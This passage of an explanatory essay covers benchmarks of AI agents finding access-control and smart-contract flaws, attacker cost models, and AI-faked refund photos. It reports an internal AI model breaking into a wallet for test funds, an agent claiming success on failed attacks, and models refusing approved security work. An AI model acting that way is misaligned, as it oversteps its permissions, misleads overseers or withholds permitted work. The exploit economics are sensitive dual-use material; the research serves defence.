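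In 59 of the 132 cases, the oracle mainly compares stored data before and after the attack. In another 59 it checks a response for protected information, and in the remaining 14 it checks for a side effect. Where it made sense, the team tested each oracle on legitimate requests, requests with the wrong person or object, and unfinished workflows, to make sure it didn't flag them. They then reviewed every run and found no wrong verdicts.

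The agents' own reports would have been a poor substitute. On UnoPim, a product catalogue system, MiniMax M2.5 treated a web status code of 200, meaning success, as proof that it had reached a protected page, although the page displayed "401 Unauthorized". In another run, the same model submitted a program that printed "VULNERABILITY CONFIRMED" when the responses looked like failures.

### What the agents found

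Six agents each attempted every flaw twice, once with access only to the running software and once with its source code as well. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Without source | With source | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
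| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

The six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once, and none of them found the other 69. Seeing the source code helped every agent, but GPT-5.4 more than doubled its success rate while Kimi K2.6 gained only about two percentage points. Agents found five flaws only when they could not see the source. This probably reflects luck as much as anything, since each agent had a single attempt in each condition.

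The Graylog flaw is of a kind that is relatively easy for agents to find. Agents did 10.8 percentage points better on flaws that depend on connecting a user or object to the right permission, and 11.9 points worse on flaws in workflows. They found none of the flaws that depend on what the data means in context.

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent found the specific flaw the benchmark was testing for. On Gitea, a code-hosting service, collaborators with read-only access are not supposed to obtain a release before it is published. Opus 4.8 inferred this rule without the source code. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in the same software but failed because it never identified the release as unpublished. This scoring fairly measures whether an agent can infer a given rule, but one of the four defects might have been enough for an attacker.

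Yang and colleagues read all 1,353 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. The most common, at 34.6 per cent, was failing to work out the rule, meaning who should be unable to do what, to which object, and when. For Opus 4.8, the most successful agent, this accounted for 59.1 per cent of failures. Across all agents, another 24.2 per cent of failures came from poor control of the experiment. For example, on Temporal, a system for running long tasks, GLM 5.2 deleted the workspace it needed to demonstrate the flaw. Agents pursued the wrong problem in 22.2 per cent of failures and misjudged their results in 14.4 per cent.

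In the remaining 4.5 per cent, the agent had the decisive evidence and did not use it. Kimi K2.6 read the source code of the automation tool n8n and found that a function for stopping a task never checked whether the caller could access that task, but it did not test whether one user could stop another's task. Testing an access rule takes more setup than testing the suspected FFmpeg flaw, which needed only a single crafted file. The agent needs at least two users, an object that belongs to one of them, and a clear idea of what the other is allowed to do with it.

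### Names and larger budgets

To measure how much recognising the software helps, the team restored its identity for 20 flaws, chosen to balance earlier successes and failures, but did not reveal the advisories. The success rate rose from 21.25 per cent to 40.83 per cent. On Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from two in 12 attempts to all 12.

Memory of old advisories accounts for only part of this. In 24.2 per cent of the attempts with names, the agent mentioned past vulnerabilities or ideas about flaws specific to that product. In others it drew on general knowledge of the product, such as how its interface works, which would help with a new flaw too. Names could also mislead the agent, as when Kimi K2.6 spent its run on Gitea chasing unrelated old vulnerabilities. In all, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure, though some of those changes may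 be due to chance.

The anonymised figure is the better measure of whether models can reason about an unfamiliar access rule. But attackers normally know which product they are attacking. For them, the true rate on an undiscovered flaw is probably between the two figures, because knowing the product helps but there is no advisory for the model to recall.

Larger budgets made less difference. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that had defeated all six agents, allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt, and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of 160 planned attempts, eight succeeded, on three of the flaws, and providers' safeguards blocked 21. Five of the eight successes stayed within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so they came from a fresh start or a newer model, not from the larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol produced four of the eight. In one failed attempt on n8n, it tried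 10,000 ID numbers and various standard attacks but ran out of time before testing the relevant rule.

GPT-6 Astra refused the task in all 20 attempts, so AnonVul did not measure that model's ability. The benchmark's results also do not include Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5, any Google model, or the newer flagships Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The 23.11 per cent therefore applies only to Opus 4.8 under tight limits, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

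### MobileCyBench and flaws that nobody had reported

AnonVul can score an agent only on flaws that somebody has already reported. *MobileCyBench*, a September 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, instead starts from the rules that each app must guarantee. The team wrote down these rules for 13 Android apps and turned them into 495 probes, automatic checks that run after an agent's attack. A probe checks whether a rule was broken, regardless of how the agent broke it, so it can detect a flaw that was unknown when the team wrote the probe.

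One of the apps belongs to Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Only Home Assistant's own app should be able to report the phone's location. A probe compares the location stored on the server before and after the attack. One agent found that, as in Graylog, the software performed a normal operation for the wrong party. Versions up to 2026.5.2 accepted location reports from any app on the phone, so a malicious app could make the phone appear to be at home.

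Of the 495 probes, 81 were general ones, which look for problems such as crashes and leaked secrets in any app. None of them detected an attack. All 124 successful runs triggered probes written for the particular app. The general probes ran only when the attacker controlled another app on the victim's phone, which was the case in 80 of the successful runs. Their failure to detect any of those 80 attacks strongly supports Yang and colleagues' point that business-logic flaws need their own oracles.

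Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws. The apps' maintainers have confirmed 12 and patched seven of those. These discoveries are the strongest evidence against the idea that agents merely remember old advisories.

Writing the probes took Zhang and colleagues about 30 hours of work per app, even with AI assistance. When the team replayed its own attacks on 24 known flaws, the probes caught 19. Most of the misses happened because no probe checked the place where the damage occurred, or because the team had not set up anything there to compare against.

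Five agents had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt. With only a deliberately obscured copy of the app, the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, broke a rule in seven of the 13 apps when it could install another app on the victim's phone. When it attacked remotely with an ordinary account, it broke a rule in two of 12. The other four agents succeeded against the same two apps. Access to the source code again helped only modestly, raising the success rate across all agents and both kinds of attack from 28.8 to 32.8 per cent.

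It means little that these rates look higher than AnonVul's, because the two benchmarks measure success differently. In AnonVul, an agent must find one particular flaw in 20 minutes, while MobileCyBench accepts any broken rule that a probe can detect and allows two attempts of two hours each. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that researchers often assess such agents in ways that don't allow comparison. MobileCyBench is closer to a real attack, since attackers rarely care which flaw gets them in. But 13 apps are a small sample, and the 28.8 per cent rate has a 95 per cent interval of 14.4 to 46.2 per cent.

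### What a low success rate is worth to an attacker

Agents still seem weak at finding business-logic flaws. The best agent in AnonVul failed in more than three-quarters of its attempts, and 12 attempts by six agents left more than half of the flaws undiscovered. A company that relied on these agents to audit its access rules would miss many flaws.

An attacker may need only one success. AnonVul's 1,584 main attempts were limited to $5 each, so they cost at most $7,920 in total. They produced 231 successes, at an average cost of less than $35 each. Whether that is cheap depends on what a flaw is worth. This is easiest to measure in smart contracts, where an attacker can make money directly from a flaw.

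How much an attacker gains by retrying depends on why attempts fail. If every attempt had an independent 23.11 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.2311)¹⁰ ≈ 0.93.

The 23 per cent success rate is an average over easy and hard flaws, so retrying would not necessarily make success almost certain. An agent that always found the same 23 flaws in 100 and never found the rest would have practically the same average but would gain nothing from retrying.

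The MobileCyBench results lie between these extremes. About 25 per cent of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, two would succeed at least once in about 43 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure was 30.8 per cent. The agents failed on the first attempt in 187 of 250 tasks, and the second attempt succeeded in only 14 of these, or 7.5 per cent. A smaller check in AnonVul points the same way. Yang and colleagues repeated ten failed attempts with the same model and conditions, and all ten failed again. They also repeated ten successful attempts, and five failed. However, they had picked the 20 cases partly because of those reversals, so the numbers are not a fair estimate of how often results change.

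Repeating the same attempt therefore helps an attacker much less than you would expect from the arithmetic. Changing something between attempts probably helps more. Six agents found 63 flaws between them, and 20 of those were each found by only one agent, so switching models is worthwhile. Source code and the product's name also help, and for open-source software like Graylog an attacker has both. They can run a private copy and make as many attempts as they like without the victim seeing them. A service that runs only on its owner's servers is harder to attack this way, because the owner could easily notice someone trying 10,000 ID numbers or an agent deleting things by mistake.

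A low success rate offers little protection when widely available software is missing an ownership check. Agents are relatively good at this kind of flaw, and an attacker who doesn't mind which product they break into can try another if an attack fails. A company whose rules depend on long workflows, or on what its data means, has more reason to be reassured by AnonVul, at least until someone tests newer models on it.

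Refusals by AI providers offer some further but patchy protection. In MobileCyBench, Claude Opus 5 refused 42.4 per cent of its runs, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. Zhang and colleagues saw no refusals from GLM 5.2. That model did worst of the five in their tests, but in AnonVul it came within about a percentage point of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

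## Smart contracts: what it costs to search for an exploitable feature

AnonVul's successes cost less than $35 each, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much a thief could earn from one. For most software, though not for smart contracts, those earnings are guesswork because they depend on who would buy the flaw or what they would do with the access.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to its code, with no employee approving the payment. Contracts run exchanges, loans and other services known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. Anyone can call a contract's public functions and usually read its code.

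A policy bypass in a smart contract can therefore be theft. The thief calls a function that anyone can call, and the contract pays out someone else's money. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers.

The public ledger also lets researchers measure how much money an attacker could take through a flaw, without stealing any themselves. They copy the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment onto a private machine, attack the copy, and add up what the attack takes.

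### Simulated thefts in SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark built this way. It came from a joint project of Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, and contains 405 contracts that attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's code, an hour to work, and a million units of the blockchain's currency on the private copy. It succeeds if it finishes with at least 0.1 units more than it started with. This minimum excludes tiny trading gains.

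This profit check is a convenient test oracle because, unlike AnonVul's oracles, it requires no knowledge of the policy. If a stranger can take a substantial sum from a contract holding other people's money, some rule has almost certainly failed.

Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. The models' training data may have described many of these thefts, so the team also looked separately at the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of those, for up to $4.6 million.

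The dollar total is a rather poor measure of skill, because two contracts account for 92 per cent of it. The team found practically no relation between how complex a contract's code was and how much its attackers took. The amount taken depended on how much money the contract held. Still, dollar amounts can show a difference between models that success rates miss. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 went on to look for other places with the same weakness.

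Each of the 405 contracts had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. An estimate of what a search costs has to include the contracts where the agent finds nothing.

### A scan of 2,849 recent contracts

Xiao and colleagues did this with contracts that had no known flaws. They started with the 9,437,874 contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum, between April and the start of October 2025. They kept those that implement a common token standard (73,542), then those with at least one trade in September (39,000), then those with published source code (23,500). Finally, they required at least $1,000 to be available for trading the token on exchanges, which left 2,849.

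On 3 October they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each contract, again in simulation. Both agents found two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476 in model usage, or about $1.22 for each of the 2,849 contracts. The table shows the rest of the calculation and what happens if model costs halve while everything else stays the same.

| | Actual cost | Half the cost |
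|---|---|---|
| Whole scan | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Per contract scanned | $1.22 | $0.61 |
| Per flaw found | $1,738 | $869 |
| Average revenue per flaw | $1,847 | $1,847 |
| Net gain per flaw | $109 | $978 |

Halving the cost multiplies the profit by nine, because model usage had consumed 94 per cent of the revenue. It also makes poorer targets worth attacking, since the average flaw has to yield only $869 to pay for the search. A cost increase of just over 6 per cent, however, would have wiped out the profit. The $3,476 cost doesn't include anybody's working time.

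It is quite plausible that the cost will halve. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, released less than six months apart, the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) used in a successful attack fell by about two-thirds. At that rate, and at a constant price per token, the cost of a successful attack would halve about every four months. That estimate doesn't cover the contracts where the agent found nothing, which accounted for most of the money spent on the scan. The team expects attackers to reduce that spending by filtering out unpromising contracts first.

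The $109 figure is not a safe forecast because it rests on only two flaws. The first was worth about $2,500, and if the agent had found only that one, the scan would have lost nearly $1,000. But the same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade. The scan roughly broke even, but luck could have changed the result a lot in either direction.

Competition matters too. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, model two parties who scan the same contracts with the same tool, so that each reaches a flaw first half the time. If a scan costs *c*, a share *ρ* of contracts have an exploitable flaw, and a flaw is worth *V*, then an attacker's expected gain per scan is

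*ρV*/2 − *c*.

The attacker breaks even when *V* is 2*c*/*ρ*. With a cost of $3 and one flawed contract in 1,000, the break-even value is $6,000. With the Anthropic scan's figures of $1.22 and two in 2,849, it is $3,476, nearly twice what the average flaw was worth. One equally good rival would have turned the small profit into a loss, and halving the cost would then have brought the attacker back to roughly break-even.

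### A calculator that changed balances

The first flaw was in a token that gives its holders a share of every transaction. The developers added a public "calculator" function to help holders estimate their earnings, but left out the keyword that would have made it read-only. Each call returned an estimate and also credited the caller with extra tokens. Xiao and colleagues compare this to a service for checking an account balance that increases the balance with every check.

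Suppose the correct estimate for a transaction is 5 tokens. A test calls the function, receives 5 and passes. The test may have run every line in the function, including the code that changed the caller's balance, so the coverage report can show 100% even though the test checked only the returned estimate. To expose the flaw, a test would have to check that the caller's balance is the same before and after the call, and few people would think to write that check for a function meant only to calculate an estimate.

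The developers didn't respond to the team's warning. While the team was arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group, an anonymous hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

The second flaw is closer to Graylog's. The contract lets anyone launch a token and collects trading fees, part of which should go to a beneficiary the token's creator chooses. If the creator chose nobody, the contract accepted whatever beneficiary the caller named, so a stranger could claim the fees. Tests in which the creator had properly chosen a beneficiary would pass, however much of the code they covered. The team found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

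### Stronger models and disputed scores

AI agents' scores rose quickly in 2026, although researchers disagreed about what the scores meant. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, of 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. On the theft tasks, which use only selected flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent, against 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports best scores of 45.6 per cent for detection and 41.5 per cent for repair on a version with 120 flaws.

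OpenAI suggests that agents do best at theft because the goal is explicit, and they keep trying until the money is gone. Agents asked to list every flaw had no such clear endpoint and sometimes stopped after finding one.

EVMbench has weaknesses. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, pointed out that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports it draws on in training. The company also examined some of the newest flaws in the benchmark and judged that at least four "high-severity" ones could not be exploited.

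*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 real thefts that took place after the release of every model tested, so the models could not rely on memory. The best agent identified 65 per cent of the flaws. But when five agents were each tried on all 22 contracts, none of the 110 pairings produced a profitable attack. This contradicted EVMbench's conclusion that finding a flaw is the main obstacle and exploiting it is easier.

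In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported much greater success in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They used an updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts that were robbed after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model in the test. With eight attempts per contract, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The set-up may explain part of the difference from the March result. Peng and colleagues required their agents to collect data from the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, whereas SCONE-bench supplies the code and a large starting balance. But the set-up alone probably doesn't explain a change from no successes to 12 out of 12 in under three months.

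Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount of money Anthropic's models take in simulated exploits has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. A few contracts that hold a lot of money can dominate such totals, so it is safer to rely on the success rates.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at $2.39 per case, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case, or 78 per cent of the money for 15 per cent of the cost. These costs don't include searching for a flaw, because the benchmark gave the agents the faulty function and the type of flaw.

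How someone directs a model may matter as much as which model they choose. Cecuro's *Specialized AI Detects 92% of Real-World DeFi Exploits Worth $97M* (2026), a press release from a company that sells automated audits, compares two agents built on GPT-5.1. On 90 contracts that attackers had robbed since October 2024, a general coding agent detected 34 per cent of the flaws and Cecuro's specialised agent detected 92 per cent. According to Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026), the general agent sometimes used most of its budget on a minor contract and never reached the faulty function, and it tended to stop after a few findings.

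Cecuro published the contracts and the general agent but kept its own agent private, so outsiders can check only the lower score. Cecuro's agent detected flaws in 92 per cent of the contracts, but those flaws were worth $96.8 million, while the 90 thefts cost $228 million. If Cecuro measured both sums in the same way, the seven or so contracts that its agent missed account for more than half the losses.

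### Did thieves use AI in 2026?

Security companies think attackers are using AI. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that attackers now probe thousands of contracts in minutes and make identical attempts on many at once (*Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars attacking old code*). That is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can send the same request to thousands of contracts.

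In the best-known suspected case of AI use, a thief stole $26 million from Truebit, a DeFi service, early in 2026 by exploiting a pricing error in a contract more than five years old. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn, another security firm, considers it a likely candidate because AI makes it cheap to read through old, neglected code. This explains why a thief might use AI, but it doesn't show that this one did.

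Truebit was one of the 12 contracts that Cheng and colleagues tested. Of the Anthropic models they tried, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit it, and both came out after the theft. The thief is therefore unlikely to have relied on a public Claude model alone, though a skilled person may have had help from one or used another company's model.

It is hard to tell whether a thief used AI, because a blockchain records what a caller did and not how the caller thought of it. A person, a fuzzer and a language model could all produce the same transaction. The thief is usually anonymous. An AI provider may have logs of the conversation but would have to know which customer to look for, and a thief who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no logs with a provider. An AI agent found the flaw in the fee contract four days before someone used it to steal $1,000, but the public transaction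 doesn't reveal whether the thief also used AI.

In the clearest case of AI theft, the developer had the logs. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) describes an incident from June that OpenAI disclosed in October. An internal research model needed test tokens for an assignment and couldn't find any, so it guessed its way into a poorly protected wallet and used the funds there. The weakness was a bad secret rather than a faulty contract, and the sum was small.

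Larger claims tend to have weaker evidence. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector*, an incident database entry, attributes more than $1.1 billion in losses in a year to AI-powered tools. Its text is AI-generated and treats the warnings in a news article as proof that AI was involved. AI can also contribute to a theft without helping the thief search for anything. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) traces the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange to staff who had AI write software for them.

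Thieves probably use AI to search contracts, since searching is cheap and the payoff is immediate. But nobody has publicly proved that AI was used this way in any particular large theft from a contract, and estimates of the total damage are guesses.

### One flaw against all of them

Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* states the usual case for pessimism: an attacker needs one working path, while a defender needs breadth, accuracy and safe repairs. Suppose that a contract has three flaws and that a scan finds each with a probability of 45.6 per cent, the best detection score on EVMbench. If the chances are independent, an attacker finds at least one flaw with probability

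1 − (1 − 0.456)³ ≈ 0.84,

while a defender finds all three with probability 0.456³ ≈ 0.09.

Developers can run the same scan before release. It costs a few dollars, while Cecuro prices a professional audit at $15,000 to more than $300,000. The calculation above also understates the benefit to defenders, because two scans with the same tool are not independent. Repeated attempts in MobileCyBench suggested that an agent that misses a flaw once will usually miss it again. A developer who scans first and fixes what turns up has therefore removed most of what an attacker with the same tool would find, even if the scan missed other flaws.

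False alarms make this harder. Cecuro's *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (2026) describes running Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on three live audit contests. The agents reported 93 flaws, none of them real. Five agents agreed on the most convincing one, and the model withdrew it after a single arithmetical objection. Cecuro has an interest in showing that general tools fail, but curl has had the same problem. Attackers and developers can both discard false alarms by trying each attack on a private copy of the blockchain, and Anthropic has released SCONE-bench's test system. However, checking whether an attack makes a profit will miss a flaw that destroys or locks up money without enriching anyone.

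Repair is a bigger difficulty. Developers can change a contract after release only if they built it to be replaceable, and 388 of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues collected were not. On the 94 contracts where the researchers could test a repair, GPT-5.5 stopped the theft in 47.9 per cent of cases, but it did so without breaking legitimate transactions in only 23.4 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 per cent of the thefts but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1.1 per cent of cases.

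If a contract can't be changed after release, developers can repair only the flaws they find beforehand, while attackers can search it again with every new AI model. Urrutia told DL News that "audited once" is no longer a serious security model, and both he and Ajayi expect defenders to search old contracts continually. If defenders find a flaw in a contract that can't be changed, the owner can still try to pause the contract or move the money out.

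Honest outsiders have much less reason to scan contracts than thieves do. A researcher who reports a flaw typically receives about 10 per cent of its value, so in the model by Gervais and Zhou a flaw must be worth $60,000 for honest scanning to break even, compared with $6,000 for theft. They conclude that widespread use of such tools could favour attackers unless bounties rise or costs fall tenfold. A contract's owner has more reason to scan than an honest outsider, because the owner could lose the whole sum and has only one contract to check. At the same $3 per scan and one flaw in 1,000 contracts, and assuming that a thief would otherwise find the flaw, scanning pays once the contract holds more than $3,000. But the owner must still be looking after the contract, and in the 2025 scan one developer didn't answer and the other could not be reached.

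## Refund claims supported by generated photographs

A shop's refund software can't inspect torn sheets or rotten fruit in a customer's home the way a smart contract can check the blockchain records it uses to decide payments. Many online shops therefore ask for a photograph of the damage. The customer uploads one and gets the money back, sometimes without returning the item. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* explains that shops waive the return because shipping, handling and inspecting a cheap or perishable item can cost more than the item is worth.

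*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 platforms, including Amazon, eBay, Temu and Taobao, and finds that all of them give some refunds without a return. The researchers also interviewed 29 people who had handled refund disputes for Chinese merchants or platforms. The platforms approve many requests automatically, based on the price and keywords in the complaint. One platform worker said requests for up to 20 yuan (about $3) are mostly approved automatically. Another said two pictures can be enough for the automatic system to pay.

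### A correct program and a broken policy

Reduced to its logic, such a feature might look like this:

```
receive a refund request for an item with a PRICE and perhaps a PHOTO
if PHOTO is missing
    refuse
otherwise if PRICE is above the limit
    pass the request to a member of staff
otherwise
    refund PRICE
```

Three tests cover every line and branch: a request without a photograph, one with a photograph for an expensive item, and one with a photograph for a cheap item. Each returns the specified result. One more test would have exposed a mistake in the code of the payment app and of Graylog, but this code has no mistake.

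The policy is to refund damaged goods, but the specification requires only a photograph, on the assumption that few customers could fake one convincingly. Even correct tests only check the program's results against the specification, so they can't detect that this assumption has become false.

Adding an image classifier that decides whether the picture shows damage would not help, because a picture of a torn sheet does show damage, even if the customer's actual sheet is intact.

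A tester could write a negative test that submits a fake picture and passes only if the shop refuses the claim. The test would fail, which would reveal the problem but not how to fix it. Graylog could fix its flaw by comparing the caller with the owner because it had both names. A refund request doesn't contain the actual condition of the sheet, so no extra comparison in the code can determine that condition.

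The assumption was never completely safe. Long before image generators, people copied pictures of damage from review sites or edited their own in Photoshop, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026). Editing took skill, but one merchant told Zhang and colleagues that now "everyone can just give an instruction". A shop could sometimes find a copied picture with a reverse-image search, but a generated picture has no earlier copy to find.

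### What police, a court and merchants established

In November 2025 an online seller in Suzhou, surnamed Gao, sent a customer a box of eight crabs. The customer claimed that six were dead and sent photographs and videos. Gao refunded 195 yuan (about $28), then noticed that the photographs and videos showed different numbers of male and female crabs. She posted her doubts online, and the police investigated. China Daily (2025) reports that the police found the customer had faked the video with AI, detained the customer for eight days and recovered the money. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) adds that the crabs shown had the wrong number of legs.

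The largest of these frauds confirmed by a court took place in Hengshan County, Hunan. A report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), describes a man who placed more than 100 orders in four months and used AI to make pictures of rotten fruit. He obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, worth about 16,000 yuan ($2,300) in all, and resold fruit cheaply. Police seized 75 phones he had used for the fraud. The court sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. The judge explained that the prison sentence would have been six to nine months if the man had not had a fraud conviction from 2024.

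In the United States, the evidence comes from merchants. Boll & Branch, an online bedding retailer, normally sends a replacement as soon as a customer provides a photograph of a defect. In early 2026 its chief executive, Scott Tannen, saw a claim with photographs of torn sheets whose cotton had not frayed as real cotton does. One of the photographs also carried an AI watermark. The company asked the customer to show the damage in a video call and never heard back. Staff then checked recent claims and found a handful of similar pictures. Bogg Bag, which makes plastic totes, received the same photograph twice from one customer, the second time with a rip added. Its customer service manager said such cases turn up only a couple of times a month.

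These merchants have good reasons for their conclusions, but no outside body has confirmed them. The same is true of two restaurants that publicized apparent fakes in autumn 2026. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports on a Los Angeles pizzeria whose owner identified a picture of a burnt pizza as AI-generated. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) covers a similar complaint about a delivery.

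Sellers on large platforms often lose disputes even when they have evidence. The owner of a citrus shop in Jiaxing filmed every package before sending it. After several buyers sent pictures of rotten or infested fruit, his daughter gave the platform the videos and the suspicious pictures, one of which had traces of a watermark. China Daily reports that the platform rejected her complaint for insufficient evidence. The orders came to less than 1,000 yuan, too little for a fraud case.

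*AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily* (肖, 2026), describes a clothing seller who agreed to refund a buyer if the buyer cut up the garment instead of returning it. The buyer's photograph showed suspiciously regular cuts, and the garment's bow and pattern had disappeared. The buyer withdrew the claim when the seller pointed this out, but made it again the next day. The platform paid the refund over the seller's objection.

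The documented fakes are probably a poor guide to how good the fakes usually are. Merchants noticed them because of wrong anatomy, impossible tears or watermarks, and the Hengshan man drew attention by repeatedly ordering the same expensive fruit. A single, well-made fake would give a merchant none of these clues. Tannen said that some had probably got through.

### Vinted, and the figures from vendors

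The European reports are mostly allegations. On Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand goods, the person who loses money is often a private individual selling old clothes. Benchmark.pl's *Oszukują na Vinted z pomocą AI. Platforma radzi, co powinni zrobić sprzedający* (2026) reports that a dispute in which a Polish buyer had allegedly used AI attracted a lot of attention on social media in August. TVP World's *AI damage scams hit Vinted sellers in Poland* describes a growing number of such disputes, with suspicious pictures and items that never came back. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* also names Amazon and the French retailer Fnac, but its summary is AI-generated and gives no details of any case. None of these accounts cites a finding by a court or the police.

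The most widely repeated numbers come from Forter, which sells fraud detection. Its chief executive told Wired in late 2025 that AI-doctored refund claims had risen by more than 15 per cent worldwide since the start of the year. Without a starting figure, we can't tell how many claims that represents. It also isn't clear how Forter recognised the doctored pictures, or how many it missed. In Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams*, Forter calls such claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse, which could be true even if they are still quite rare. The same article reports that 44 per cent of British businesses suffer from returns and refund abuse, but that figure covers every kind of abuse, including people who wear clothes once and send them back.

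Estimates of total return fraud are large but uncertain. Practical Ecommerce quotes an estimate by the National Retail Federation and the returns company Happy Returns that about 9 per cent of the $849.9 billion of goods returned in the United States in 2025 involved fraud, which would be about $76 billion. Modern Retail cites the same two organisations for a share of about 14 per cent and losses of over $100 billion a year. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for fraud involving generated pictures. Experts told Modern Retail that other methods, such as making an empty box appear to have arrived at the warehouse, remained more popular.

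The writer for Practical Ecommerce knew of no reliable figures for AI-assisted refund fraud in the United States. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell from their interviews how common it is in China either. The losses could be minor or run to billions, and nobody has published evidence that would show which.

### When reviewing every claim pays

Suppose that a refund costs a shop $30, and that a careful review costs $8 and catches every fake. If a share *q* of claims are fake, reviewing a claim saves 30*q* dollars on average. Reviewing every claim pays if

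30*q* > 8, so *q* > 8/30 ≈ 27 per cent.

If the shop receives 1,000 claims a month and 50 are fake, reviewing every claim costs $8,000 and saves $1,500, so it makes sense to pay them all without review.

Now suppose that image generators attract new cheats while the number of honest claims stays at 950. Reviewing every claim becomes worthwhile only when the number of fakes reaches 346, about seven times as many as before. Just below that number, the shop loses more than $10,000 a month to fakes, but reviewing every claim is still not worthwhile.

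Image generation can also raise the 27 per cent threshold. If better fakes mean that the same $8 review catches only 60 per cent of them, each review saves 18*q* dollars and the threshold rises to 44 per cent. The shop then has less reason to review claims, even though fraud has increased.

Reviews also deter people, which changes the calculation. Consider someone who wants a $30 refund for an undamaged item and must spend *c* dollars' worth of effort on the fake. If the shop reviews a randomly chosen share *r* of claims and simply refuses the fakes, cheating stops being worthwhile when

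(1 − *r*) × 30 ≤ *c*.

When a convincing fake took $20 worth of work, a shop could deter cheats by reviewing a third of claims. If it takes $1 worth, the shop must review 97 per cent. If being caught also costs the cheat $270, through a fine or a lost account, reviewing about 10 per cent is enough even when fakes cost $1. But for most small claims the penalty seems to be close to zero. Chen's complaint about her father's citrus shop fell below the threshold for a fraud case, and a merchant told Zhang and colleagues that people who fail "still keep the item".

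The calculation also assumes that whoever pays to review a claim would otherwise pay the refund. On a marketplace, the platform often decides the dispute but the seller bears the loss, so the platform has less reason to spend the $8. A seller who wants to fight a claim, however, may spend far more. One fruit seller told the researchers that the profit on an order was about one yuan. Other sellers paid doubtful claims because a bad customer review would cost them more than the refund.

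### Checks, errors and honest customers

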